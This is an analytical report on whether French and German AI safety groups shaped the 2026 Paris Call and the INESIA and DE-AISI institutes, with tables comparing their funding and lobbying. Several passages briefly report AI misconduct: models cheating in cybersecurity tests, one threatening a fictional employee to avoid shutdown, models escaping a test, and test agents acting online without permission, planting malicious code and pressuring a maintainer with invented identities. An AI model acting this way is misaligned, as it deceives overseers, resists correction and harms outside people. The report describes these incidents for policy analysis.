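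| Auditors choose what to test and may publish their findings | Developers support outside evaluation "where appropriate"; signatories publish findings that are not sensitive | Partly adopted |
| Companies report and investigate serious incidents quickly and publicly | Signatories share timely information, with no duty to inform the public | Partly adopted |
| Governments prepare an international response, including ways to shut systems down | Rapid alerts between signatories; developers build their own shutdown mechanisms | Partly adopted |
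| Negotiate international thresholds and an authority that can verify them | No negotiations and no such authority | Absent |
| Independent scientists and civil society at the table | Researchers took part; four civil-society organisations signed | Adopted for this meeting |

The Paris Call covers most of the subjects on the groups' list but weakens each request. Where the groups wanted an obligation, the signatories usually offered to share information or to recognise a need. The Call omits the two requests that would have limited what developers may build.

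The similarities are also weak evidence of influence. The Finnish call, which came three days before the groups published their list, included requests for transparency, independent evaluation and information-sharing, and the Paris Call mentions the Finnish call by name. French drafters could have found most of what they needed there, in the companies' Seoul commitments, or in the EU's Code of Practice. Even the reference to loss of control was not new, because the governments at Bletchley had expressed concern about it in 2023.

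The groups can answer that they had asked for these measures earlier. CeSIA's spring 2026 poll covered international red lines, compulsory independent audits, stronger liability for AI companies, and compulsory incident reports. CeSIA reported that large majorities across the political spectrum supported all four. The Paris Call includes the last three in some form, without the compulsion. The poll gave officials a reason to think such measures would be popular, but the Call omits red lines even though they were popular too.

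SaferAI and AI Safety Connect signed the Paris Call, while CeSIA criticised it and is not listed as a signatory. The text promises a common framework for company risk management, which SaferAI works on. It does not contain the binding limits that CeSIA had asked for.

### Why France changed its position

In March 2025 Chappaz still told parliament that rules should govern the uses of AI and not the technology itself, a position France had defended with Germany and Italy during the AI Act negotiations. In November 2026 France asked other governments to sign a declaration on safety standards for the models themselves, at every stage from training onwards. The safety groups had spent years wanting France to accept this principle, so the change matters to them even though the declaration is voluntary.

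Macron's language also changed. In February 2025 he promised that France and Europe would "accelerate". Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that after the Paris meeting in 2026, he wrote that AI posed "real risks to our collective security" and that people had already seen this.

Those words point to the events of 2026, above all the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face. CeSIA's July newsletter also reported the British safety institute's finding that every leading model it tested had tried to cheat in cybersecurity exercises. That month, an organiser from the Paris Peace Forum opened a UN event held with the French foreign ministry. According to the UN transcript, he said that AI in cybersecurity had been a niche subject when the forum took it up in 2024 and had become a geopolitical one in 2026.

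In October Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI, a format he also uses for nuclear weapons and space (Loupia, 2026, *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*). The same month, hackers defrosted the refrigerators of about 700 French shops, spoiling food and starting fires. France blamed Iran, and the foreign minister called it the first large-scale act of cyber sabotage on French soil. Open Magazine doesn't report that the hackers used AI, but officials who had just dealt with such an attack had little need for a think tank to explain why a model that is good at hacking could be dangerous.

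Other governments also put pressure on France. It had stayed out of the Finnish initiative, letting a smaller country lead on a subject for which Paris had hosted a world summit. The Security Council then met on AI on 23 September. France could regain some of the lead by issuing its own declaration instead of joining another country's initiative. Its partners also gained from the declaration. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

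France held the G7 presidency that year, which gave the groups another chance to be heard. Segerie's CV lists influence on the G7 as part of CeSIA's French work. The leaders met in Evian in June, and the Paris Call cites an AI meeting there as one of the foundations for its own commitments. But the summit is weak evidence of a turn towards safety. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) found that digital matters' share of the leaders' commitments fell from 47 percent the year before, largely because the leaders made so many commitments overall.

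The companies' position had changed even more than the governments'. In September 2026, large AI developers called for a slowdown, according to Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive* (2026). Forsdick's *'Our industry sees the risks and is concerned'* (2026) reported that European executives from Anthropic and Microsoft had joined the call. So France no longer had to choose between a safety declaration and the goodwill of every major American company.

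In a CNBC interview quoted in Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026), Arthur Mensch of Mistral was more critical, accusing the leading developers of using the safety debate to cover up their own "negligence". Six weeks later, Mistral signed the Paris Call. Signing was consistent with his criticism, because if the danger comes from careless American rivals, better supervision of the most powerful models mostly costs those rivals money. The Call also requires little of developers who release open models, as both Mistral and Hugging Face do. Developers acknowledge that users may strip out safeguards and that it is important to address this risk while "preserving the benefits of open-weight development", but they do not commit to any action.

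Safety therefore fits into France's industrial plans more easily than it did in 2025. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) describes France as far behind the United States and China in building models and trying to gain influence in AI security instead. But Macron added safety to his industrial policy without replacing any of it, and France is still trying to catch up. On 2 December, three weeks after the Paris Call, the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced a public-private programme for European research on sovereign AI. The Élysée published another "Paris call" that day, for European industrial leadership and competitiveness. Eight European groups also agreed in Paris to work together to "win the AI race", in the words of Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026).

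Comparing the two meetings is the best available test of the groups' own influence. Before the first, CeSIA had good access and, with two of the world's best-known AI scientists, proposed red lines, but it got nothing into the declaration. By the second, it had more experience and a longer list of supporters, but the circumstances around it had changed more. Models could now hack, two had escaped from a test, and companies and other governments were asking for action. These changes could probably have produced something like the Paris Call without the French groups.

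The groups may still have affected the details. SaferAI's director, Henry Papadatos, is among the signatories, and his organisation has long argued for the kind of risk management promised in the text. A dated draft that changed after SaferAI commented on it would be good evidence of SaferAI's influence. The text changed slightly on the day. Canada's version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities, and the French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, adds "verification". The safety groups had asked for verification, but any of the governments involved might have asked for it too.

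Prohibition is the groups' most distinctive request, and French diplomacy has moved least on it. Macron did call that week for a ban on AI that endangers children, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026). The Global Call also mentions the manipulation of children, but Macron had been campaigning to protect children online for years before the Call existed.

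Binding rules at home have come even more slowly. In March 2025 Chappaz told the committee that in June the Assemblée nationale would debate a cybersecurity bill that would impose security duties on some 15,000 organisations. The full Assemblée had still not debated it when Macron convened his defence council in October 2026, almost two years after the EU's deadline.

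## Did they bring about the French and German AI institutes?

France and Germany have each set up an AI safety institute, called INESIA in France and DE-AISI in Germany. A small group should find it easier to win an institute than a binding rule, because a government can create an institute without passing a law or confronting a company. The German case is the better test of influence because KIRA published a fairly detailed design nearly 15 months before the government acted, and the federal lobby register shows what KIRA and several other lobbyists asked for.

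### INESIA: four state bodies under one name

France did not build a new organisation. According to LNE (2025), the state testing laboratory, INESIA has four members:

- ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency;
- Inria, the national research institute for computer science;
- LNE itself;
- PEReN, a government team with expertise in digital regulation.

The national security secretariat, SGDSN, which works for the prime minister, leads the INESIA network with the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. Clara Chappaz, the AI minister, inaugurated INESIA on 31 January 2025. Its tasks are to evaluate how reliable and capable AI models are, make advanced models more secure, and support regulation.

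The members have complementary skills. If ministers wanted to know whether a new model could help criminals attack a hospital, ANSSI could describe a realistic attack, Inria could work out how to measure the model's contribution, and LNE could run a test that others could repeat.

However, INESIA is not a separate legal entity, as Wählisch (2026) points out in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*. It therefore can't sign employment contracts, so its members have to lend it their own staff. France 2030, the state's investment programme, supports the network, but LNE's announcement gives neither a budget nor staff numbers. Any total would depend on how much of each member's work is counted as INESIA's. LNE had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems by the launch, but it did them on its own over more than 15 years, so they don't show what the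 network has added.

The joint leadership may also cause trouble. The security secretariat has good reason to want to learn about problems with a model early, while the directorate for enterprise exists to help French companies grow. If INESIA found a serious flaw in a Mistral model, the directorate might prefer that nobody published it.

### Who asked for a French institute

Institut Montaigne made the earliest prominent request for a French AI institute in April 2023, a year before CeSIA existed. It is a large Paris think tank that covers most areas of public policy, not an AI safety group. Its January 2024 paper *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA* ("For a French AI authority") complained that Britain, the United States and Singapore had announced institutes in the meantime and that France was late.

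The think tank proposed that France create an AI evaluation centre in 2024, bringing together the organisations already working on the subject. Parliament would then turn the centre into a statutory authority that would assess the most advanced AI and help companies manage risks and comply with the AI Act.

INESIA looks very much like the first step, a few weeks late. This is good evidence that the government took up the proposal, but a government short of money could easily have had the same idea itself, since linking four existing bodies costs far less than founding a fifth. The second step, which would have required a law and probably a real budget, has not happened.

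CeSIA says it advised the French government and had close links with LNE. This is plausible, since LNE and ANSSI, which make up half of INESIA's members, both took part in CeSIA's round tables before the summit. But Institut Montaigne had already published its plan when CeSIA started, and France signed the Seoul summit's statement on AI safety institutes in May 2024. CeSIA is therefore unlikely to have influenced whether France had an institute, though it may have influenced what INESIA's members thought worth testing.

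France also had a deadline, because it was about to host a world summit on AI and the two previous hosts, Britain and South Korea, both had institutes. LNE presented INESIA as France's entry into an international network that already included Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Governments in such different places didn't all need a safety group in the capital to persuade them, which supports the sceptics' view that states copy one another.

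### Germany's two-year delay

Germany signed the Seoul statement with France, eight other countries and the EU, but then did very little about it. In October 2024 Privitera and Leicht complained about its lack of determination. In KIRA's second article, on 17 March 2025, Fox and Leicht wrote that Germany and Italy were the only signatories outside the international network.

Fox and Leicht mainly argued that, without experts of its own, Germany would depend on Britain or the United States to share dangerous findings in time. They thought those countries might not do so, particularly when the findings mainly concerned British or American interests. Even a willing partner would want to know that somebody in Berlin could understand the information. They did not think the EU's AI Office could fill the gap, because it has no mandate for national security and companies talk less freely to a regulator.

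KIRA sent the article to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and the ministries for digital affairs and the economy on the day it appeared. This was about three weeks after a federal election, so the ministers would soon leave office. The timing still made sense because the civil servants would stay and the parties were discussing what the next government should do. Fox and Leicht mention that well-known German AI researchers had also recently called for an institute in an open letter.

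Four months later, in July 2025, there was little sign that any of this had worked. That month the new government answered questions from the far-right AfD party in *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* ("Risks from autonomous behaviour of AI systems"; Bundesregierung, 2025). The AfD asked whether Germany would set up a central body to monitor AI systems that can modify themselves. The government replied that a forthcoming law would settle which authorities supervised the market. It also described the Seoul network as open to research programmes and regulators. On that reading, Germany could take part without founding a new institution.

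Another answer illustrated KIRA's point. The AfD asked what the government knew about tests in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had threatened a fictional employee to avoid being shut down. The government replied that it had no further information. It said it drew partly on the International AI Safety Report, of which KIRA's director was a lead writer, for the abilities and risks of such models in general. So KIRA had some influence on what German officials read about AI risk, even while they ignored its main request.

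Germany's National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, approved the institute on 8 June 2026, more than two years after the Seoul summit. The next day the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the institute would follow the British model and bring together world-leading experts to test new models quickly (dpa, *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, 2026).

### A virtual institute in Berlin

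DE-AISI started work in Berlin on 31 August 2026 without any ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). It is so far a "virtual" institute. Two existing authorities supply what the government calls its nucleus: the cybersecurity authority BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur (BNetzA), which regulates networks such as electricity and telecommunications.

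The BSI deals with security, such as a model's ability to hack, and the BNetzA with safety more broadly. Invest in Berlin, the city's business promotion service, reports that they are also increasingly looking at loss of control, which is close to the safety groups' main concern.

This first phase resembles INESIA more than the British institute. DE-AISI has no regulatory powers, but both of its parent authorities do, and the BNetzA is at the centre of Germany's enforcement of the AI Act. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, see this as a problem for testing unreleased models. A developer may fear that if the testers find a dangerous weakness, the BNetzA will use the finding to ask the European Commission to take action against it. The developer could then refuse access, and the institute would learn nothing. Pralle and colleagues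 suggest that DE-AISI could share only general findings with the two authorities, never confidential details about one developer.

KIRA had raised the same concern in its 2025 article. It wanted a clear division of labour between the institute and the BNetzA, and advised against using a traditional public authority. For now, the government has done roughly the opposite.

An institute can also be too weak. Wählisch notes that the British institute may lose access to a company's next model if it criticises the company too harshly, while the company can mention the government's tests in its own reports without revealing the results. He wants Germany to decide in advance which authority must act on a serious finding and when the public should hear of it. That is hard to combine with what Pralle and colleagues recommend, because developers will be less willing to cooperate the more certain they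 are that findings will reach a regulator.

In July 2026, AI agents that the British institute was testing acted on the live internet without permission. One tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute had given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it, but the institute found and disclosed the incident itself. Wählisch concludes that Germany's institute needs continuous monitoring and outside review of serious incidents. KIRA's registered requests are about status, staff and secrecy, and include neither of these measures.

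### What the government has not decided

The first open question is the institute's remit. The National Security Council seems to have had mainly cybersecurity in mind, according to Pralle and colleagues, but the nucleus also covers safety. The digital ministry has promised a second phase with more subjects and more capacity, in which the institute is also supposed to assess the opportunities of AI and pass security findings on to business and civil society.

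Researchers have argued for a much wider remit. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* describes a detailed concept by academics from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the cybersecurity centre CISPA, Oxford and Freiburg. They proposed a "roof" connecting industry, science, standard-setters and the authorities. According to Wählisch, DFKI researchers also want the institute to study privacy, ethics and the use of AI in jobs, healthcare and policing. KIRA and the industry association Bitkom want to limit it to national security.

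There are good arguments for both a narrow and a broad remit. A small team that studies everything from bioweapons to job applications will probably do none of it well. But most Germans are more likely to be affected by AI when they apply for a job than through a biological attack, and an institute that ignores such uses may struggle to justify its public funding.

Even with a narrow remit, the institute must decide which models to cover. Pralle and colleagues argue that it shouldn't limit itself to general-purpose models, since a specialised model trained on genomes might help somebody design a dangerous pathogen. But if it covers too many kinds of model, its staff will pay too little attention to the leading ones.

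The government has not settled the location either. Berlin is the seat for the first phase only. Saarland's government offered to help with the rent if the institute came to Saarbrücken, Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and members of the Bundestag put forward Dresden and Darmstadt. The choice could affect the remit, because Saarbrücken is home to CISPA and a large part of the DFKI, whose researchers want the broader version. Pralle and colleagues prefer Berlin because the institute will mainly advise ministries, sometimes at short notice and perhaps with classified material.

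Funding and legal form are also undecided. Proposals range from about €60 million a year, the figure KIRA took from Britain in 2025, to at least €75 million. Bitkom proposed the higher figure in its June 2026 position paper, *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, and also called for at least €100 million for the first two years. It wants the money released only as the institute hires first-rate people. This is sensible because an institute that has to spend its budget by the end of the year will fill its posts with whoever is available.

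On 27 October 2026, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026) reported that the German government still had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or funding, and intended to build it up step by step.

### KIRA's five requests

The Kira Center (KIRA) set out its requests in *AI Security Institute* (2025), its entry in the lobby register. The table shows what had happened to each request by late October 2026. It also compares the entry with KIRA's March 2025 article and Bitkom's paper, because the dates bear on who influenced whom.

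| Registered request | KIRA's article, March 2025 | Bitkom's paper, June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An institute on the foreign model | Yes, the British one | Yes, the British one | Met, though still virtual |
| No regulatory role | Yes | Yes | Met |
| A federally owned company like SPRIND | Yes | Yes, without mentioning SPRIND | Open |
| Freedom from public pay limits | Only implied, as "competitive" terms | Yes | Open |
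| Access to classified material | No | Yes, in the medium term | Open |

Two requests are met, three are open, and the government has refused none.

SPRIND is a company, wholly owned by the German federal government, that funds risky inventions. Germany normally bars organisations that depend on federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees. A 2023 law lets SPRIND exceed this limit for compelling reasons and carry 30 percent of its yearly allocation into later years. An institute with the same freedoms could make an offer to an engineer at a leading AI company within days, and buy computing time when an important model comes out instead of waiting until the budget allows it.

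Pralle and colleagues favour this solution but stress that the company form alone would achieve little. Parliament would have to grant the exceptions by law, as it did for SPRIND. The government would also remain the sole shareholder, appoint the director and be able to give instructions, so the institute's independence would depend on how ministers used these powers.

The government met KIRA's two least distinctive requests. The British institute isn't a regulator either, so a ministry that copied it would have met both without reading KIRA's paper. But the British institute is part of a ministry, not a company. If Germany chooses a company like SPRIND, the idea will have come from somewhere else, and KIRA proposed it well before Bitkom did.

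The register is less useful for the other two open requests. KIRA's current entry dates from 30 June 2026, three weeks after the decision, and Bitkom had by then published both requests in almost the same terms. KIRA's 2025 article doesn't mention classified material, and mentions pay only in passing. KIRA may have advised Bitkom, Bitkom may have influenced KIRA, or both may have talked to the same officials. Both papers link to the same *Financial Times* article, which suggests some contact or shared reading, but anybody looking into the British institute could have found that article.

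### Mythos and the British example

Anthropic's Mythos model is the obvious rival explanation for the decision. Anthropic revealed the model's hacking abilities in April 2026, and the National Security Council approved the institute about two months later. By then, KIRA's article had been with the ministries for more than a year.

Wildberger gave Mythos as an example of what the institute should test. Wählisch writes that a public debate about using the model to attack Germany's financial system made the idea of an institute widely known. CERTAIN thought Mythos had given the question "new urgency", and adds that the BSI and the digital and interior ministries were already in talks.

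Mythos frightened officials, and German ministers could also see from its release that a country needed an institute like Britain's if it wanted access to such models. Germany had no access to Mythos at first, and the BSI had to contact Anthropic. Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States involved in the release, according to CERTAIN. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* reported in June that the EU was also still trying to get access to the leading models, without any confirmed success.

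KIRA had predicted almost exactly this situation when it warned against relying on what allies chose to share. It deserves credit for that, but the prediction doesn't show that KIRA had influence, because ministers who had never heard of it could have drawn the same conclusion from Mythos. KIRA's earlier work would matter more if it had prepared officials to respond with an institute rather than, say, more money for the BSI.

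There is some evidence against that. The German government announced an institute first and had still not chosen a legal form or a budget almost five months later. A ministry in a hurry would probably have used a finished design if it had one. The government seems to have adopted the general idea from Britain and to be working out the details slowly.

Italy would make a useful comparison. It signed the Seoul statement, was outside the network in March 2025, and faced the same model, Mythos, in the spring of 2026. It isn't on Bitkom's list of countries with an institute in June 2026. If Italy continues without one, Mythos alone was probably not enough to bring about the German institute, and something in Germany made a difference. That might have been KIRA, but Germany's big industry associations would be at least as likely a reason.

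### Industry wanted an institute too

Bitkom has more than 2,300 member companies, and KIRA has only a few lobbyists. If both tell the digital minister the same thing, the minister will probably cite Bitkom's support in the cabinet. The day after the decision, Bitkom asked for at least as much money as the British institute gets and repeated that labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics were handled well elsewhere.

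Bitkom's paper cannot have started the process, however. According to the paper, the government was already planning to keep its Seoul promise, and only the design was still open. Bitkom was trying to influence that design.

The KI Bundesverband, which represents more than 600 German AI companies, had earlier sent a letter to members of the Bundestag, the Chancellery and nine ministries. *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (Rothe, Abbou and colleagues, 2026), dated 7 May, relies heavily on the British institute's tests. In those tests, Mythos became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting to full takeover, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The association complained that Europe had no access to such models and no reliable picture of what they could do.

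The letter calls for a national task force on AI and cybersecurity, research money and European defences against AI-assisted attacks, but not for an institute. Only the KI Bundesverband's register entry, *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), describes the association's goal as a national AI safety institute. The entry dates from 29 June, three weeks after the government had decided to create one. The task force would have done some of the same work, so the change of label isn't dishonest, but someone who read only the entry would give the association too much credit for the institute.

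OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026) also states that the company supports a German institute and contributes its experience from other countries. The entry dates from 5 August, eight weeks after the decision.

The register doesn't establish that OpenAI joined in only afterwards. It is a good source for what lobbyists want, but its dates show when an organisation filed or changed an entry, not when it first called a ministry. The KI Bundesverband sent its letter more than seven weeks before the date on its entry, and KIRA published its first article five months before it registered the subject. OpenAI may have been talking to officials for months, or it may have started in August.

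The companies' support is easy to understand, because an institute without powers can't fine them and a good result from a government laboratory helps them sell models to banks and ministries. German firms would also get better warning of attacks. Even the inspection industry's TÜV-Verband, whose members test everything from lifts to cars, welcomed the institute and asked for close ties between research and practice.

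So KIRA was asking for something that no powerful company opposed and several wanted. The sceptics expect safety groups to succeed in such cases, and the companies' position makes KIRA's own contribution very hard to isolate. Critics can also point out that the version of AI safety KIRA and industry both support leaves out discrimination and workers' rights. The academics who wanted to include them have so far got only a vague promise of a broader second phase.

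KIRA probably had little effect on the decision to found DE-AISI. It was one of the few organisations asking for an institute in 2024 and 2025, but officials took no visible action until a new model and a British success changed their minds. KIRA has a better chance of influencing the institute's design. The government's files from 2026 could show whether officials took the SPRIND idea from KIRA, from Bitkom or from colleagues who had set up SPRIND, but National Security Council papers are unlikely to become public soon.

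## Money, university ties and access compared with Britain and the United States

In 2025 KIRA asked the German government for an AI institute that would cost about €60 million a year, while KIRA itself raised less than €180,000. The anglophone hubs have far more money than the continental groups and longer-standing ties to universities, and in London some of their people hold senior government posts. The continental groups have a binding law to work on in their own region, but anglophone groups work on it too.

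| Organisation | Money | University ties | Way into government |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIRA, Berlin | €170,001–180,000 in donations, 2025 | Director studied at Oxford | Sends papers to ministries; director was a vice-chair for the EU's Code of Practice |
| CeSIA, Paris | About $338,000 planned for its first year | Courses at ENS and Paris-Saclay; scientific director teaches at Sorbonne University | Round tables with French regulators, workshops with diplomats |
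| The Future Society, Boston and Europe | €1.99 million budget, 2023 | Began at Harvard | Six meetings with European commissioners' staff, 2022–2024 |
| Future of Life Institute, United States | $21.3 million revenue, 2024 | President is a professor at MIT | Staff in Brussels and a hired consultancy |
| GovAI, London | $11.9 million spent, 2025 | Began at Oxford, now separate | Lends staff to government; a director was a vice-chair for the Code |
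| AI Security Institute, London | £66 million a year | Scientists from Oxford and elsewhere | Belongs to the government |

### Budgets in Berlin, Paris and London

KIRA's finances are the easiest to follow, because the German register lists an organisation's large donors and gives each amount within a €10,000 band. Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), KIRA's current entry, shows that the GTR Foundation donated between €110,001 and €120,000 in 2025. Reinhard Wiesemann, an entrepreneur from Essen, gave more than €30,000, and the Mercator foundation more than €10,000. KIRA received no public grant above €10,000.

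According to KIRA's previous Lobbyregister entry, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), the GTR Foundation gave at most €40,000 in 2024, Wiesemann gave more than €50,000, and Joel Richard gave more than €40,000. Richard is not among the large donors for 2025. If the GTR Foundation had not increased its gift, KIRA would have raised less in 2025 than it spent on lobbying alone.

CeSIA started on a similar scale. In its appeal on Manifund, it budgeted $212,000 for the equivalent of six full-time staff, or about $35,000 each, plus $74,000 for programmes and $52,000 for offices, travel, computing and other general costs. It had raised $150,000 by then. Besides the funders already mentioned, CeSIA thanked the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and "a recently established Swedish foundation" in its launch announcement. Ryan Kidd, a donor on Manifund, paid for most of the textbook. The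 $2 million that Longview recommended in December 2025 comes to $1 million a year, about three times what CeSIA planned to spend in its first year.

GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the nearest British equivalent to these think tanks. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts its spending that year at $11.9 million, almost double the year before and about 60 times KIRA's donations. About a fifth of this, some $2.4 million, went on facilities and equipment, including fitting out a new London office. That is seven times CeSIA's planned budget for its first year. GovAI ended 2025 with 40 full-time staff.

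One Brussels think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, comes close to GovAI in size. It had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff in 2025, according to its *2025 Impact showcase* (2026). But it works on several technologies, and its advanced AI programme has since become a separate foundation.

Even GovAI is small compared with Britain's publicly funded AI Security Institute, which has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing resources. The government plans to invest another £120 million in the institute, nearly twice its current annual budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) presented the package as a way both to protect the country and to help British AI firms grow. Safety funding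 in Britain is thus part of industrial policy, much as it now is in France.

The British institute's budget may also be bigger than what the field's largest donor gives to AI safety in a year. The institute's £66 million is almost $90 million at the exchange rate of late 2026. Coefficient Giving, the American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed about $50 million to AI safety in 2024 and more than $336 million over the years, according to Longterm Wiki, a website that compiles data on the field.

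Private money still allows some American groups to grow very fast. FAR.AI, a safety research group, announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that it had secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. These commitments may cover several years, but even spread over five they would come to $6 million a year, almost 18 times the cost of CeSIA's first year.

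All the safety groups are small next to the companies they want to regulate. The digital industry's spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025, according to an analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reported in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Those figures cover all digital laws, but even if the companies spent only 2% of the 2025 total on the AI Act, that would be about €3 million.

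### Advocacy spending per post

The Future of Life Institute declared €446,619 in spending on EU advocacy for 2024 in the EU Transparency Register, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute* (2026). The figure includes staff salaries and payments to a consultancy, Dentons Global Advisors.

| Organisation and year | Declared spending | Full-time posts | Spending per post |
|---|---|---|---|
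| KIRA, 2024 | €40,001–50,000 | 1.2 | €33,000–42,000 |
| KIRA, 2025 | €110,001–120,000 | 2.25 | €49,000–53,000 |
| Future of Life Institute in the EU, 2024 | €446,619 | 3.25 | €137,000 |

In 2024, the only year with figures for both, the institute spent at least three times as much per post as KIRA. Part of the difference arises because KIRA does all its own lobbying, while the institute's total includes fees for the consultancy, whose staff aren't counted in its 3.25 posts. The institute must therefore have spent less than €137,000 per post on its own staff, but outsiders can't tell how much less because the entry doesn't list the consultancy's fees separately.

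KIRA's amount could also reflect low pay or a narrow definition of lobbying. If someone spends a month on a study of data centres and a day sending it to ministries, an organisation could reasonably count the whole month or only the day. The Future Society's EU entry, for instance, includes time spent on research and interviews about AI rules.

The disclosure rules also differ between registers. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a profile on a website that republishes EU register data, notes that since September 2021 non-commercial organisations have not had to declare a lobbying budget. The Future Society left that field blank, although it declared two full-time posts. The Future of Life Institute gave its figure voluntarily. Adding up the budgets that safety groups declare in the EU register would therefore leave out spending by groups that chose not to disclose it.

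French law is stricter on this point. NGOs and companies have had to declare their lobbying spending under the same criteria since 2017 (Transparency France, 2025). But the French register counts only contacts that the lobbyist initiates, a rule criticized in a hearing of the Assemblée nationale's law committee. A meeting counts if CeSIA asks a ministry for it, but not if an official invites CeSIA. The register is therefore likely to miss more of a group's access as the group becomes better known.

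The Future of Life Institute's entry in Germany's lobby register (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) declares €0 and no staff posts for lobbying in 2025. But it also names three people who lobby, and describes direct meetings with members of the Bundestag about autonomous weapons and the state's ability to deal with advanced AI. Most likely, these meetings were too few to count as even a small part of a post, so the zeros alone would wrongly suggest that the institute did no lobbying in Berlin.

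Britain has even less comparable data. Its statutory register covers consultants who lobby for clients, so organisations that lobby through their own staff, as most think tanks do, don't have to register. GovAI's annual report gives no separate figure for lobbying. The available data show that the Future of Life Institute spends more in Brussels than KIRA does in Berlin, but not which of them spends its money better.

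### Does foreign money set the agenda?

It is hard to say which money is foreign. *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports CeSIA, GovAI and FAR.AI, gets its money from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, although the fund is usually counted as American. The bulletin also describes a Swiss non-profit, formerly called Polaris Ventures, that funds work on AI misuse and on cooperation between AI systems. CeSIA's Swedish foundation and the German platform Effektiv Spenden are continental too, and the EU paid for some of the French bootcamps. Continental Europe therefore has its own donors, although many share the outlook of the anglophone ones.

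The best evidence for the critics is in The Future Society's accounts. In 2023, when negotiators settled the AI Act, five named donors supplied €1.92 million of its €1.99 million budget. At least three of them were American, and one was the Future of Life Institute, which gave €365,000, or 18 percent of the budget. The institute and The Future Society both lobbied on the Act. An official who heard the same concern from both might have taken it for the view of two separate groups, not knowing that one helped fund the other.

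Another €377,000 came from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages funds for wealthy people who recommend where the money should go. The register therefore lists the foundation rather than the original donor. The entry also gives a Boston address for both the head office and the EU office. Europeans may lead much of The Future Society's work, but in 2023 it was legally based in the United States and got a large part of its money from there.

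KIRA depends especially heavily on one donor. If the GTR Foundation had withdrawn its funding in 2025, KIRA would have had between €50,000 and €70,000 left, enough for about one salary. Any director in that position would consider the donor's preferences before choosing the next project. The register lists the gift as general support for KIRA's charitable purpose, so KIRA is formally free to choose its projects, but the foundation could stop a general gift as easily as one tied to a project.

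Larger groups can also depend on a single donor. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute received about €38.5 million in donations, more than 99.9 percent of it from the Lightcone Foundation. The institute's earlier wealth came mainly from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, whose 2021 gift was worth $665.8 million according to Longterm Wiki. Unlike KIRA, the institute has enough in reserve to turn down its next donor.

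A group can share a donor's priorities without having adopted them from the donor. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists efforts to restrict AI among Tallinn's priorities, which match CeSIA's campaign for red lines. But his fund may have supported CeSIA because the group already wanted red lines. Its founders had been teaching students about catastrophic risks for two years before the centre existed, often with very little money, which suggests that their conviction came before the funding.

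KIRA and GovAI have no large named donor in common, yet both took up the economics of computing power in 2025. KIRA estimated how many chips Germany needs. GovAI compared the cost of a data centre in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and found it about the same in both. GovAI's other work for American policymakers that year included export promotion and how the Department of Labor could measure AI's effects on jobs. A donor worried about catastrophe would not think of these topics first. Both groups were responding to governments that wanted to talk about growth and competition.

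According to NEWS.am's account of the Politico profile, which also counters the critics, the Future of Life Institute has ties to Silicon Valley but found itself opposing Google and Microsoft. This rebuts the crude charge that technology money buys rules that technology companies like, but not the subtler charge that a few people who got rich from software have decided which of its dangers deserve a lobby. The subtler charge applies to Tallinn, Buterin and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune is behind Coefficient Giving.

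Donors seem to decide which groups exist and how large they become, while governments have more influence over what the groups work on from year to year. Rights and labour groups that worry about AI have had no donor comparable to Tallinn or Moskovitz, and that absence probably matters more than anything a donor has told CeSIA or KIRA to do.

Public funding could make the groups less dependent on private donors but more dependent on the officials they try to persuade. Britain already funds outside safety research through its institute, which offers more than £15 million in grants and works with researchers abroad. A continental laboratory might therefore get its first public grant for AI safety from Britain.

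### Professors, centres and courses

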